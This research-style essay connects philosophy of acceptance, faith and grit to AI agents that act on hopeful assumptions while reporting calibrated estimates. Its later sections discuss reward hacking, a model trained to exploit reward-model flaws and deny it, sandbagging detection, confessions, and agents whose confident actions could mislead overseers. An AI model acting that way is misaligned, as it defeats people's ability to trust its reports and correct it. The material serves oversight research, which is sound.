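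Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) contrasts belief, a passive feeling, with acceptance, an active policy. A lawyer can't make herself believe that her client is innocent just because her job requires it. Her belief responds to the evidence involuntarily, and it doesn't change when she leaves the building. As Soter points out, it would be very odd to believe on Tuesdays, but not on Thursdays, that Mercury is the closest planet to the Sun. Acceptance is voluntary, so the lawyer can accept her client's innocence for professional reasons and stop accepting it after the trial.

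Suppose a mathematician thinks a conjecture has a 10% chance of being true, and a proof would be valuable enough to justify a week's work at those odds. On Monday she adopts the conjecture as a working assumption for the week. She works out what follows from it, learns a technique that is useful only if it holds, and puts off looking for counterexamples. On Wednesday a friend offers her a bet in which she wins $1 if the conjecture is false and loses $8 if it is true. She is willing to take it because she still thinks the conjecture has only a 10% chance of being true, so she expects to gain 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $8 = 10 cents. The bet is consistent with her work because it reflects what she believes, while the work relies on something she has only assumed.

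She could instead try to reflect the 10% in everything she does, but even if the conjecture were true, spending a tenth of each day on it probably wouldn't produce a proof. The parts of a plan have to fit together. Bratman starts from this need, which he thinks is basic for agents with limited resources who must coordinate with others and with themselves over time.

A planner can go wrong by mistaking acceptance for belief. Cohen treats acceptance as all-or-nothing, and holds that people who accept some premises are committed to any consequences they can see. But several premises can be much less likely to be true together than individually. If a plan rests on ten independent assumptions, each 90% likely, there is only a 35% chance that all ten are true. The planner can ignore the small doubts while choosing the next step, but has to include them when estimating how likely the plan is to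 work.

It is also unclear how easily people can act on an assumption without believing it. Soter describes acceptance as a kind of gate that stops a belief from having its usual effects on reasoning and action. She argues that people have the mental mechanisms for this because they use similar ones to control the effects of their emotions. Her evidence comes from research on emotion, so it makes her account plausible but doesn't show how well people can keep an accepted premise from influencing their beliefs.

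### Committing before all the evidence is in

Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, defines faith in a way that covers both religion and everyday trust. On her view, a person has faith in a claim when they take an action that turns out better than the alternative if the claim is true and worse if it is false, and they prefer to commit to it before seeing more evidence. Suppose Ann and Erin both think there is a 90% chance that Dan can keep a secret. Ann tells him one of hers. Erin asks someone else about him first, then does the same. Both started with the same belief and took the same action, but only Ann showed faith, because Erin wanted more evidence before committing.

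Buchak denies that faith means believing more than the evidence supports or acting as if one's probability were higher than it is. People who treated a claim as certain whenever they acted would bet a million dollars on it to win a penny. They would also have to lie when asked how strongly they believed it, because answering a question is an action too. An agent that planned with an inflated probability would similarly misstate its confidence unless it kept that number out of its reports.

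In her main example, the risky act is worth 10 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, while the safe act is worth 1 either way. The risky act is therefore better whenever the claim has more than a 10% chance of being true. Whether to look for more evidence first is a separate question. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it if some possible result would change the choice.

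Suppose the claim has a 30% chance of being true, and a test gives the right answer 90% of the time. Committing now is worth 3. Testing first, and taking the risk only after a good result, is worth

0.3 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.66 × 1 = 3.36,

where 0.66 is the chance of a bad result. But if the delay would reduce the payoff of 10 by more than about 1.3, it is better to commit now. If the claim instead starts at 90%, even a bad result leaves it at 50%, so the test can't change the decision and any costly delay is a waste.

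On the standard theory, faith is therefore rational when the claim is probable enough to justify the act and waiting would lose more than the evidence is worth. This is more likely when any evidence against the claim would be inconclusive. Buchak also defends a less standard theory that allows people to give extra weight to the worst outcomes. People who do this can rationally refuse evidence even when waiting for it would lose them nothing, because it might mislead them into giving up something that would have worked.

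A claim can be "probable enough" to act on and still be improbable, so Buchak's account gives no reason to inflate its probability. In a letter published in *Lara Buchak replies* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013), she says that people shouldn't manufacture high probabilities that their evidence doesn't support.

The doubts that Kaddour and colleagues recorded partway through coding runs were inconclusive in this sense, so an agent with similar doubts has good reason to commit to finishing its attempt. Buchak (2017) similarly argues in *Faith and Steadfastness in the face of Counter-Evidence* that such commitment lets people carry out long, risky projects they might otherwise abandon.

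### Needing more evidence before giving up

In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) doubt that a commitment of this kind explains perseverance. People starting a long project often can't foresee what it will demand, so they can't allow for every setback when they commit. And someone who avoids evidence about her own ability, for example by never running a race or showing anyone her writing, won't learn what to improve.

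The second objection is weaker than it looks, because Buchak's definition allows people to seek evidence for any purpose except deciding whether to go on. A programmer committed to an approach can still read every error message to find the next repair. The first objection is harder to answer, but a short commitment reduces the problem because the climate agent can foresee more about the next hour than about the next week.

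In Morton and Paul's own account, a person's goals can affect what she believes. They observe that people often quit because they lose confidence, not because they are tempted by something easier. They argue that the same evidence often permits more than one reasonable conclusion, and that people differ in how much evidence they need before changing their minds. A person may have a standard that suits her goals, as long as it is reasonable on evidential grounds alone. Once she commits to a difficult goal, she should therefore need more evidence before concluding that she will fail.

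A student choosing between English, physics and political science could reasonably rule out English after one disastrous grade. Once she has chosen physics, one bad exam shouldn't be enough to make her quit. She still remembers the result and changes how she studies, and if bad results keep coming, she eventually becomes much less confident. This higher standard for quitting doesn't apply to evidence she had before she chose. An adult who has repeatedly tried and failed to run a mile in under ten minutes can't make it reasonable to expect a career as a world-class runner just by resolving to have one.

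Morton and Paul don't recommend grit to everyone. A student with little money who stays in a course and fails it may lose his funding and have to leave college, so he may do better to respond quickly to signs of trouble.

Morton and Paul's account is hard to combine with calibrated forecasts. In the stopping model, an agent that starts with a 30% belief that its task is solvable should be at 20% after ten failures. If it keeps saying 30% until the twentieth failure, its forecasts will be overconfident, because only 20% of the tasks it has failed ten times will be solvable. Once the agent knows the starting probability and how often attempts succeed on solvable tasks, Bayes' rule determines what its belief should be after each failure. An unfamiliar task leaves more room for disagreement, because nobody knows either number. Morton and Paul mainly discuss such cases, and they state their view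 in terms of outright belief without working out the details for probabilities.

The philosopher Berislav Marušić objects in *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) that Morton and Paul overlook the importance of freedom. He says their view doesn't easily explain how a person's reasoning before she commits to a goal fits with her reasoning after. The physics student might ask why an exam result that would have put her off the subject last month now means so much less. In earlier work, Marušić had argued that people who sincerely resolve to do something that is up to them should believe they will do it, even when statistics suggest otherwise. Morton and Paul reply that people who need grit usually don't know whether success is up to them.

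Morton and Paul object to keeping "two sets of books", one attitude for predicting success and another for deciding whether to continue. They compare someone who accepts that they will probably become a celebrated novelist, while thinking the chance is very low, to someone who climbs a ladder they believe is unsound. But the ladder is a bad risk because a fall is much worse than staying on the ground. Morton and Paul accept that a large enough prize can justify acting on an unlikely assumption, as it did for Galef's founders. They are concerned with people who have other good options, for whom a prize is rarely large enough.

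The disagreement affects what an agent can report. An agent that persists as Buchak describes can report a lower probability of success after every failure and still carry on. If it persists as Morton and Paul describe, its estimate of that probability falls slowly, so the probability it reports does too.

### Believing in a project

Anna Salamon's *Believing In* (2024) draws a similar distinction from ordinary speech. At an early test session of the Center for Applied Rationality, Salamon expected predictions when volunteers were asked to write down something they believed, but they gave answers such as "kindness" and "the environment". She now thinks that believing *in* something is a different and equally legitimate attitude, closer to investing in a project than to betting on a result. Someone who believes in a bakery puts resources into it and expects further investment to have good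 returns. They may also be likely to persist through considerable hardship and not be too surprised if the bakery fails.

In Salamon's most detailed example, she aims to finish a difficult email in three hours, although she expects it to take longer, perhaps ten. The target helps her decide how long to spend on each sentence. She says she learned to separate targets from predictions partly by playing about 20 hours of difficult games, where she practised trying her hardest to win while knowing she probably wouldn't.

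One reviewer of the essay thought that most of this was an ordinary belief that investing in the project will pay off, plus a public commitment to it, and suspected that the three-hour target works by self-deception. That criticism would be right if Salamon had to expect to finish in three hours, but she says she doesn't. Her distinction may add little to the theory of acceptance, but it explains why a person can sincerely say "I believe in this" about a project that will probably fail.

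*Little Echo* (2025) cites "I believe that we will win", a slogan for the US men's team at the 2014 football World Cup, which the team didn't win. It pairs Salamon's distinction with a maxim from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Beliefs are for being true. Use them for nothing else." Yudkowsky adds that anyone who needs something good to happen should use a plan.

### Deliberate self-deception

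In *Dark Arts of Rationality* (2014), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares defended the practice that Yudkowsky's maxim forbids. He argued that people don't directly control their motivation, and that certain false beliefs gave him energy he couldn't otherwise find. He kept these beliefs in mental compartments. Overall, he thought it moderately likely that he could eventually understand any idea that another human had understood, but when a subject overwhelmed him, he entered a compartment where he was certain of it. In another, he believed that his willpower never ran out. He found this more effective than telling himself that it hadn't run out yet, which he thought was closer to the truth.

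He went further with his work on AI. His considered view was that dangerous AI might be decades away and was one threat among several, but he had trained his intuitions to feel that there were only 15 years left, because this made him work harder. He warned that the method could cause guilt and intense stress, and didn't recommend it to others.

Soares's method differs from acceptance because he tried to feel certain, at least for a while, whereas the mathematician only has to organise her week around the conjecture. His method also makes errors harder to notice. The belief about willpower may have been less false than he thought, since Morton and Paul cite a large replication attempt that casts doubt on the theory that willpower runs out with use.

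Some readers agreed with what Soares did but not with how he described it. One commenter argued that people can commit fully to a task by changing what they pay attention to, without deceiving themselves about why they are doing it. Another quoted Nathaniel Hawthorne's warning that nobody can wear one face in private and another in public for long without becoming confused about which is real. *A Dialogue on Doublethink* (2014) replied that the accuracy of people's beliefs always limits their ability to achieve goals. A commenter there disagreed because he had met many people who reasoned better than he did but achieved less because they lacked stamina.

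Soares has since disclaimed the essay in a note at the top, which says that people can get all the same benefits without making their beliefs less accurate. Neither the essay nor the note offers evidence beyond personal experience, but his change of mind matters because his original case depended on his having found no honest alternative that worked.

### Whether the combination is honest

Suppose the climate agent reports a 10% chance of finding the cause, then works as if it will succeed. It asks for more memory, drafts a repair plan and tells other agents to prepare for a new simulation. In the agent's defence, its report is accurate and the group can read it. People also know that working towards an outcome doesn't mean expecting it, just as they don't accuse a lawyer of lying for defending a client she thinks is guilty.

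However, the court knows the lawyer's role, so it doesn't take her speech as evidence of her private opinion. An AI agent has no such established role. People normally infer what others believe from what they do, so a group that sees the agent preparing a new simulation may decide that the "10%" in its report was too cautious. Members who never read the report have only the agent's actions to judge by.

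What observers can infer from an agent's decision to continue a task depends on what they know about the stakes. Suppose the task has four hours left and the answer is worth fifty hours of computing. Continuing makes sense at any chance of success above 8%, so an observer who knows this learns only that the agent's estimate is above 8%. An observer who thinks the answer is worth eight hours will conclude that the estimate is above 50%, when it could be much lower.

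A more serious problem arises when others read what the agent writes. Cohen asks whether we should presume that people assert what they believe or what they accept. In a repair plan, "the fault is in the ocean code" is a harmless working assumption to the agent that wrote it. But if another agent copies the sentence into a summary as a finding, the group receives a false report even though nobody lied.

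Salamon proposes a test for a chief executive who wants staff and investors to commit to a business: would the executive's statements still have their intended effect if listeners could see how he or she arrived at them? The climate agent passes if the group would still support four more hours of work after seeing its estimate and its reasons. It fails if its energetic updates keep the project alive only because people mistake them for confidence. But the test covers intended effects, and an agent can mislead people without intending to. It therefore has to disclose enough to prevent the likely misunderstandings, for example:

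"I'm planning the next hour as if the fault were in the ocean code. I think there is a 4% chance that the fault is there and that I can prove it in time, and a 10% chance of finding the cause by any route in the four hours left. I'm continuing because you valued the answer at fifty hours of computing. I'll reconsider in an hour, or sooner if a test rules out the ocean code. The draft repair plan depends on this assumption."

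The message labels the assumption and gives the agent's actual estimate of how likely it is to be true, separately from the chance of overall success. It also explains why the agent is continuing despite such low odds, when it will reconsider, and which of its other documents should not be read as findings. The agent should volunteer all this to anyone likely to rely on its work. It should also label the repair plan itself, because a reader may see the plan without the message.

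Disclosure doesn't give the agent permission to spend other people's resources. The mathematician can risk a week of her own time on a conjecture she doubts, but the climate group owns the computing time and may decide that the answer is no longer worth fifty hours.

An agent with the kind of grit Morton and Paul describe would also have to disclose that it is deliberately slow to lower its estimate after setbacks. They say that an impartial observer doesn't need to guard against despair and can respond to the same setbacks sooner. The group is closer to that observer's position, so it should also get the estimate that an impartial reader of the agent's log would give.

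## Systems that keep separate numbers for acting and for reporting

In the previous section, the climate agent stated both its working assumption and its actual estimate. A developer could build this separation into the system, so that the agent acts on one number and reports another. Some reinforcement learners already store two such numbers, although their designers did this to improve exploration rather than reporting.

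### Reinforcement learners with two values

Fujimoto and colleagues trained a robot controller on the lower of two critics' estimates. If that estimate has a false peak, the controller settles there and stops trying the movements that would expose the error. In *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) therefore kept the lower estimate for learning but explored with an upper one, the critics' mean plus a multiple of half the gap between them.

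Suppose the critics value one movement at 4 and 6, and another at 5 and 5. The lower estimates are 4 and 5, so training favours the second movement. With a multiple of 2, the upper estimates are 7 and 5, so exploration leans towards the first. The mean, which is 5 for both, is the best of the three numbers to report, though it is probably still too low because both critics learn from targets that use the lower estimate.

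The agent recalculates its exploratory policy before every action, so the optimism can affect the critics only through the experience the agent collects. On the hardest task, controlling a simulated humanoid, the agent scored 5,033, compared with 4,586 for a leading method that explores with the lower estimate. When Ciosek and colleagues replaced the upper estimate with the lower one in their own method, performance fell on this task but changed little or not at all on the others.

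A later paper, *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), applies the idea to tasks with safety limits. Its agent picks exploratory actions using a high estimate of reward and a low estimate of harm. Because those actions might not be safe, anyone supervising the agent would need to see a more cautious estimate than the one it explores with.

In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) trained one network to play Atari games in 32 ways. The reward for each was the game score plus β times a bonus for novelty, with β ranging from 0 to 0.3. The bonus never fades completely, so the designers included β = 0 to switch it off. The value estimate for β = 0 leaves out the bonus, so it is the one to report.

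The agent averaged 8,400 points on *Pitfall!*, where no earlier agent had scored above zero without human demonstrations or hand-designed features. A version with a single exploratory policy did about as well on *Pitfall!* but failed at Pong, scoring −9.4. The version with 32 policies scored 19.6 at Pong when it played with β = 0. On some other games, the agent did worse than the one it was built on. It scored 68,700 on Beam Rider, for example, compared with the earlier agent's 188,200. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspected that learning to explore interfered with learning to score, because both used the same network.

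Their next system, *Agent57* (2020), used separate networks for the game score and the novelty bonus, and also learned which of its policies to use. It was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games, but it needed a lot of practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57 scored about 3,100 on the game Alien after 1 billion frames and 253,000 after 90 billion.

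In *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) separate the two numbers most cleanly. Their agent picks the action with the highest q + b, where q is an ordinary value estimate and b is a separately learned bonus. To get b, they create a random function f and train a second network on rewards chosen so that its correct value estimate is exactly f. If f is 0.8 now and 0.5 at the next step, with a discount of 0.9, the reward is 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35. The network's error is large for actions the agent has never tried and shrinks with experience, so the largest error among several such networks can serve as b.

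In a grid with no rewards, this agent was the only one tested that visited all 1,275 reachable positions. On six Atari games it did about as well as the others. Since b affects only the choice of action, q is the number to report. But q can still contain accidental errors, and for an untried action it is little more than a guess.

None of these experiments checked whether the reportable number was accurate. That number also applies only to a particular policy. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the most exploratory policy in *Never Give Up* outscored the one with β = 0, so the β = 0 estimate would not have forecast the exploring agent's score. A research group needs a forecast for the policy its agent follows.

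### Separate reporters for language models

A language-model agent has no q that a developer can read directly, so the developer has to build the reporter. The simplest reporter is a second copy of the model that reads the agent's log. Kaddour and colleagues' forecasters worked this way and were badly overconfident, even when told to look for bugs. A separate number is therefore not necessarily more accurate, and the reporter also has to learn from outcomes.

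*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trains two small models together to play text games. One model keeps a list of claims about the game, such as where an object is, and labels each on a scale that includes "confirmed", "probable" and "doubtful". The other reads the list and chooses actions. With one base model, average success was 14.5 percentage points higher than with the best ordinary training, and with another it was 5.3 points higher. The claims also became more accurate during a game, with the Brier score falling from 0.40 to 0.28.

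This design uses one model to state beliefs and another to act, but it doesn't keep separate numbers, because the stated beliefs guide the actions. The model that states the beliefs gets part of its reward when the game is won, which could favour useful claims over true ones. The other parts of its reward, including one for factual accuracy, counter this.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) proved that if a model is overconfident and its more confident answers are more often right, the update that raises accuracy conflicts with the one that improves calibration. Rewarding right answers also reinforces the confidence that tends to come with them. Their method therefore trains a single model with one reward for the words of its reasoning and another for the words that state its confidence.

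On five mathematics tests, calibration error fell from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, while accuracy matched that of a model trained only for correctness. Accuracy was also 4.3% higher than with Damani and colleagues' combined reward, although they had found almost no loss of accuracy in their own tests. The confidence reward is based partly on the model's average success over several attempts at the same problem. If the model solves a problem on three of eight attempts, the average pulls all eight forecasts towards 37.5%. This average is a steadier target than a single result, but it doesn't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones.

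### Confessions and switchable reporters

Ordinary training may punish honest reports. Smyth and colleagues point out that a grader may prefer a report that claims complete coverage to one that admits a gap. Joglekar and colleagues introduced OpenAI's confessions in 2025 to remove this penalty. After its main answer, the model writes a second report on what it did, and training rewards that report only for honesty.

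Suppose an agent uses a forbidden shortcut to make a program pass its tests, which earns it 1 point. If a single grader scores everything and deducts 0.5 for admitting the shortcut, the agent earns more by staying silent. If a separate grader instead gives up to 1 point for an honest confession, the agent can earn 2 by confessing and only 1 by staying silent. The shortcut still earns its point, so confessions make misconduct easier to find without discouraging it. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as missing little misbehaviour, but notes that it trains the same weights that perform the task.

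Asking for an extra report without training it can achieve much less. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave a model 100 logs in which an important database query had never returned. When asked directly, the model could always tell that data was missing. Rocchia then asked it to answer a question that depended on the query and to attach a structured record with a section for anything unresolved. About 70% of the records stated that nothing was unresolved. The other 30 mentioned the gap, but never when the main answer had left it out.

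Dietz and colleagues use an adapter for reporting, a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model works and is turned on to review the result. They tested it on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward model and to deny doing so.

| Reviewer | Exploiting responses flagged | Clean responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0% | 100% |
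| The original model, without the secret training | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with its best adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The adapter used knowledge that an outside reader didn't have. It is less clear whether the adapter had access to what the model was computing as it wrote the response. The best version, which was right 96% of the time, processed the whole response again with the adapter on. Versions that used the model's original internal states were right 85% to 87% of the time.

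Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) trained one adapter to work on many modified copies of the same model. It helped an investigating agent identify the hidden behaviour of 59% of test models, compared with 53% for the next best tool. On a model with 52 trained habits, it revealed 16, but never the overall aim behind them. It also produced false reports. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33% of responses from models trained to underperform, but also in 16% of responses from similar models with other faults.

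Reporters can make false confessions as well as false denials. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested models for false confessions to four traits that nobody had trained into them. Llama-3.3-70B made them on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, and two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Developers should reward reports for accuracy, not for the number of faults they admit. These adapters describe behaviour and do not forecast success, but a forecaster could use the same arrangement.

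### Can training change the report and leave the work alone?

If the actor and the reporter share weights, training either one may change both. This is a realistic worry because the value axis in Qwen3-8B affected both the model's stated confidence and its backtracking. More direct evidence comes from *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), which found that training several small models on statements expressing beliefs about themselves, including their competence, also changed how often they gave up on hard problems.

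The effects of training on one kind of report can also spread to another. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes models that learned to judge whether programs contained bugs. Rewarding honesty about buggy programs also changed the verdicts on correct ones. Almost no level of reward increased honesty from the start without making the model call some correct programs buggy.

Sharing weights between acting and reporting doesn't always harm task performance. Hathidara's agent completed about as many tasks after its stated confidence had fallen by two thirds. A developer who wants a guarantee can freeze the actor and train only an adapter for reporting. Training the adapter then can't change the actor's behaviour, as long as the actor never reads the reports. If the developer later trains the actor further, the reports may no longer be accurate, and the adapter will need retraining and retesting.

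### A forecast that doesn't explain the conduct

If a separate reporter gives a 10% chance of success while the actor behaves as if the chance were 60%, the report may be accurate, but it no longer explains why the agent continues. Models describe themselves poorly even without this split. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between models' direct predictions of their own behaviour and what they did. The correlation rose to 0.16 when models were asked about AI assistants in general, which suggests that their self-descriptions are mostly general knowledge about AI.

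A forecast can be useful without explaining the agent's behavior. If the climate group only wants to know whether the search will succeed, it can judge the reporter by its record. But a good record of predicting whether searches succeed is no evidence of what the agent will do when circumstances change, for example whether it will stop when the budget is cut. To find that out, the developer would have to change the budget and watch what the agent does.

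The forecast also depends on the stopping rule. In the stopping model, an agent has a 12% chance of success if it will make up to 10 attempts and a 26% chance if it will make up to 38. Both numbers are accurate, so the reporter needs the actor's stopping point to choose between them. A user who sees only "26%" can't tell how much computing that chance requires. The report should give the probability along with the remaining budget and the stopping condition. An inflated belief in the actor makes that condition harder to report, because the actual stopping point depends on a number the user never sees.

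### An optimistic actor's words

The actor can undo the separation by filling its log with sentences such as "this is clearly the cause", which people and other agents then read. These sentences may also mislead the reporter, as confident closing language misled Advani's AI judges.

One way to keep the actor's tone from swaying the reporter's forecast is to show the reporter only the actor's commands, their results and the changed files. But the actor's written reasoning can contain useful evidence, such as a doubt about a test, so removing it may make forecasts worse. Another way is to train the reporter on many of this actor's logs, scored against what happened, so that it learns how weakly the actor's use of words like "clearly" predicts success. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses the probabilities the model assigned to its own words throughout a run, whereas earlier methods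 mostly used those of the final action. To test whether any of these reporters responds to tone, a developer can rewrite the same log in a hopeful tone and a gloomy one and compare the forecasts.

Hiding the actor's reasoning from the reporter doesn't help people who read that reasoning. The developer would still have to label the actor's working assumptions for them, as in the climate agent's message.

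### One estimate with explicit stakes

In a simpler design, the agent reports a single calibrated estimate and also acts on it, using the value of success, the penalty for each step and a stopping rule. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested most of this design. In its simplest task, one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can commit to a box or first check one, and each check multiplies the final reward by a discount γ. The best rule is to commit to the most likely box if its probability is above γ, and otherwise to check it.

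Suppose the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. Committing at once is worth 0.6. If γ is 0.8, checking first is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.74, so the agent should check. If γ is 0.5, the best plan that starts with a check is worth only 0.45, so the agent should commit. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but checking reduces the payoff more when γ is lower.

Qwen3-8B followed the best policy in 94% of games when it was given the probabilities, up from 23% without them. Its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625, close to the maximum of 0.649. The model could already do the reasoning but lacked the probabilities. When the researchers turned off its written reasoning, it followed the best policy in only 20% of games, even with the probabilities.

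The gains were much smaller on more realistic tasks, where the probabilities had to be estimated. For a task in which the model decided whether to look up a fact, Ding and colleagues first corrected its stated confidence using past results. This reduced the calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029, but the average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293. On a coding task, a model trained with reinforcement learning but without the estimates always tested first, whatever the penalty for testing. With the estimates, it adapted to the penalty, and its reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268.

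A separate small network produced the estimates on the coding task. Developers can therefore train the forecaster separately from the actor and still use a single number for both acting and reporting. The controversial step is giving the actor a more hopeful number than the one in the report.

That step could still be worthwhile in two situations. If confidence improves the quality of the work, as it did for Compte and Postlewaite's lawyer, an agent with a single accurate number loses that improvement. And if the value of exploring is too hard to calculate, a bonus such as Wahab and colleagues' b is a practical substitute. But b doesn't need to be a belief about success, because a developer can add it to the choice of what to try next without changing the estimate of success. Until someone shows that confidence makes a language model work better, the single estimate is the better default,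 because users can check it against results and change the agent's persistence by changing the stakes.

### An experiment to decide between the designs

A direct test would compare five versions of one agent. Each would be given the value of the answer and the cost of an hour of computing, so only the differences below could explain the results.

| Version | Source of the forecast | What guides the work |
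|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The agent writes forecasts but gets no reward for accuracy | Training for success |
| Joint | The same weights, rewarded for success and accurate forecasts | The jointly trained weights |
| Apart | A separate adapter, trained on the actor's logs | The baseline actor, which never sees the forecast |
| Apart and optimistic | An adapter trained on this actor's logs | The baseline actor, steered towards confidence |
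| One estimate | An adapter trained on this actor's logs | The baseline actor, given the forecast and a stopping rule |

The baseline has to write forecasts too, because stating a number might itself change how an agent works. The versions should also train on runs of similar length, because length alone can change how persistent an agent is.

The tasks could be 200 software and data problems, arranged in matched pairs, that take an expert four to eight hours. One problem in each pair would have a known solution, and the researchers would remove something essential from the other, such as the only data that could identify the fault, without making the gap visible at the start. The agent could use up to eight hours and stop whenever it liked. Each version would try every task four times, giving 400 runs on solvable tasks. If the runs were independent, that would be enough to detect a fall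 in the success rate from 50% to 40% about four times in five.

Quitting makes forecasts hard to score, because an agent that forecasts a 5% chance of success and then stops always fails, whether or not it could have succeeded. The researchers should therefore override a random fifth of the decisions to quit and make the agent use its full budget. Each forecast would state the chance of success if the agent used all its remaining time. The overridden runs would count five times in the calibration score, to represent the similar runs that ended early.

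The main measures would be:

- **Success:** the share of solvable tasks completed, along with the number of retries and of different approaches.
- **Wasted effort:** the hours spent on unsolvable tasks, and how often the agent abandoned a solvable one.
- **Calibration:** the Brier score and AUC of forecasts made after fixed periods, such as one hour and four hours.

The times have to be fixed because a forecast can look informative just by tracking how long a run has lasted. In some of Hathidara's data, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output predicted success at least as well as the trained agent's confidence. Researchers should also compare successful and failed attempts at the same task, to separate confidence that reflects the task's difficulty from confidence that reflects how the attempt is going. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores the last,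 average and lowest confidence in a run separately, which would show whether an agent that ended a run with high confidence had reported low confidence earlier.

The researchers should also combine success and waste into one total. Suppose an answer is worth 20 hours of computing. An agent that solves 50 tasks in 1,000 hours gains nothing overall, while one that solves 45 in 600 hours gains the equivalent of 300 hours. Researchers who compared only success rates would pick the wrong agent. They should repeat the test with a higher value for the answer, because extra persistence might be worthwhile only then.

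If the joint version abandons more solvable tasks than the baseline and has a lower total, calibration training has harmed its persistence, and developers should train the reporter separately. If it matches the baseline on solvable tasks and wastes less time on unsolvable ones, they can train the two together. The case for optimism holds only if the optimistic version has a higher total than the version with one estimate, at both values assigned to the answer, while its adapter's forecasts stay accurate. If it has the higher total only when the answer is worth more, developers should first try a better stopping rule for the version with one estimate.
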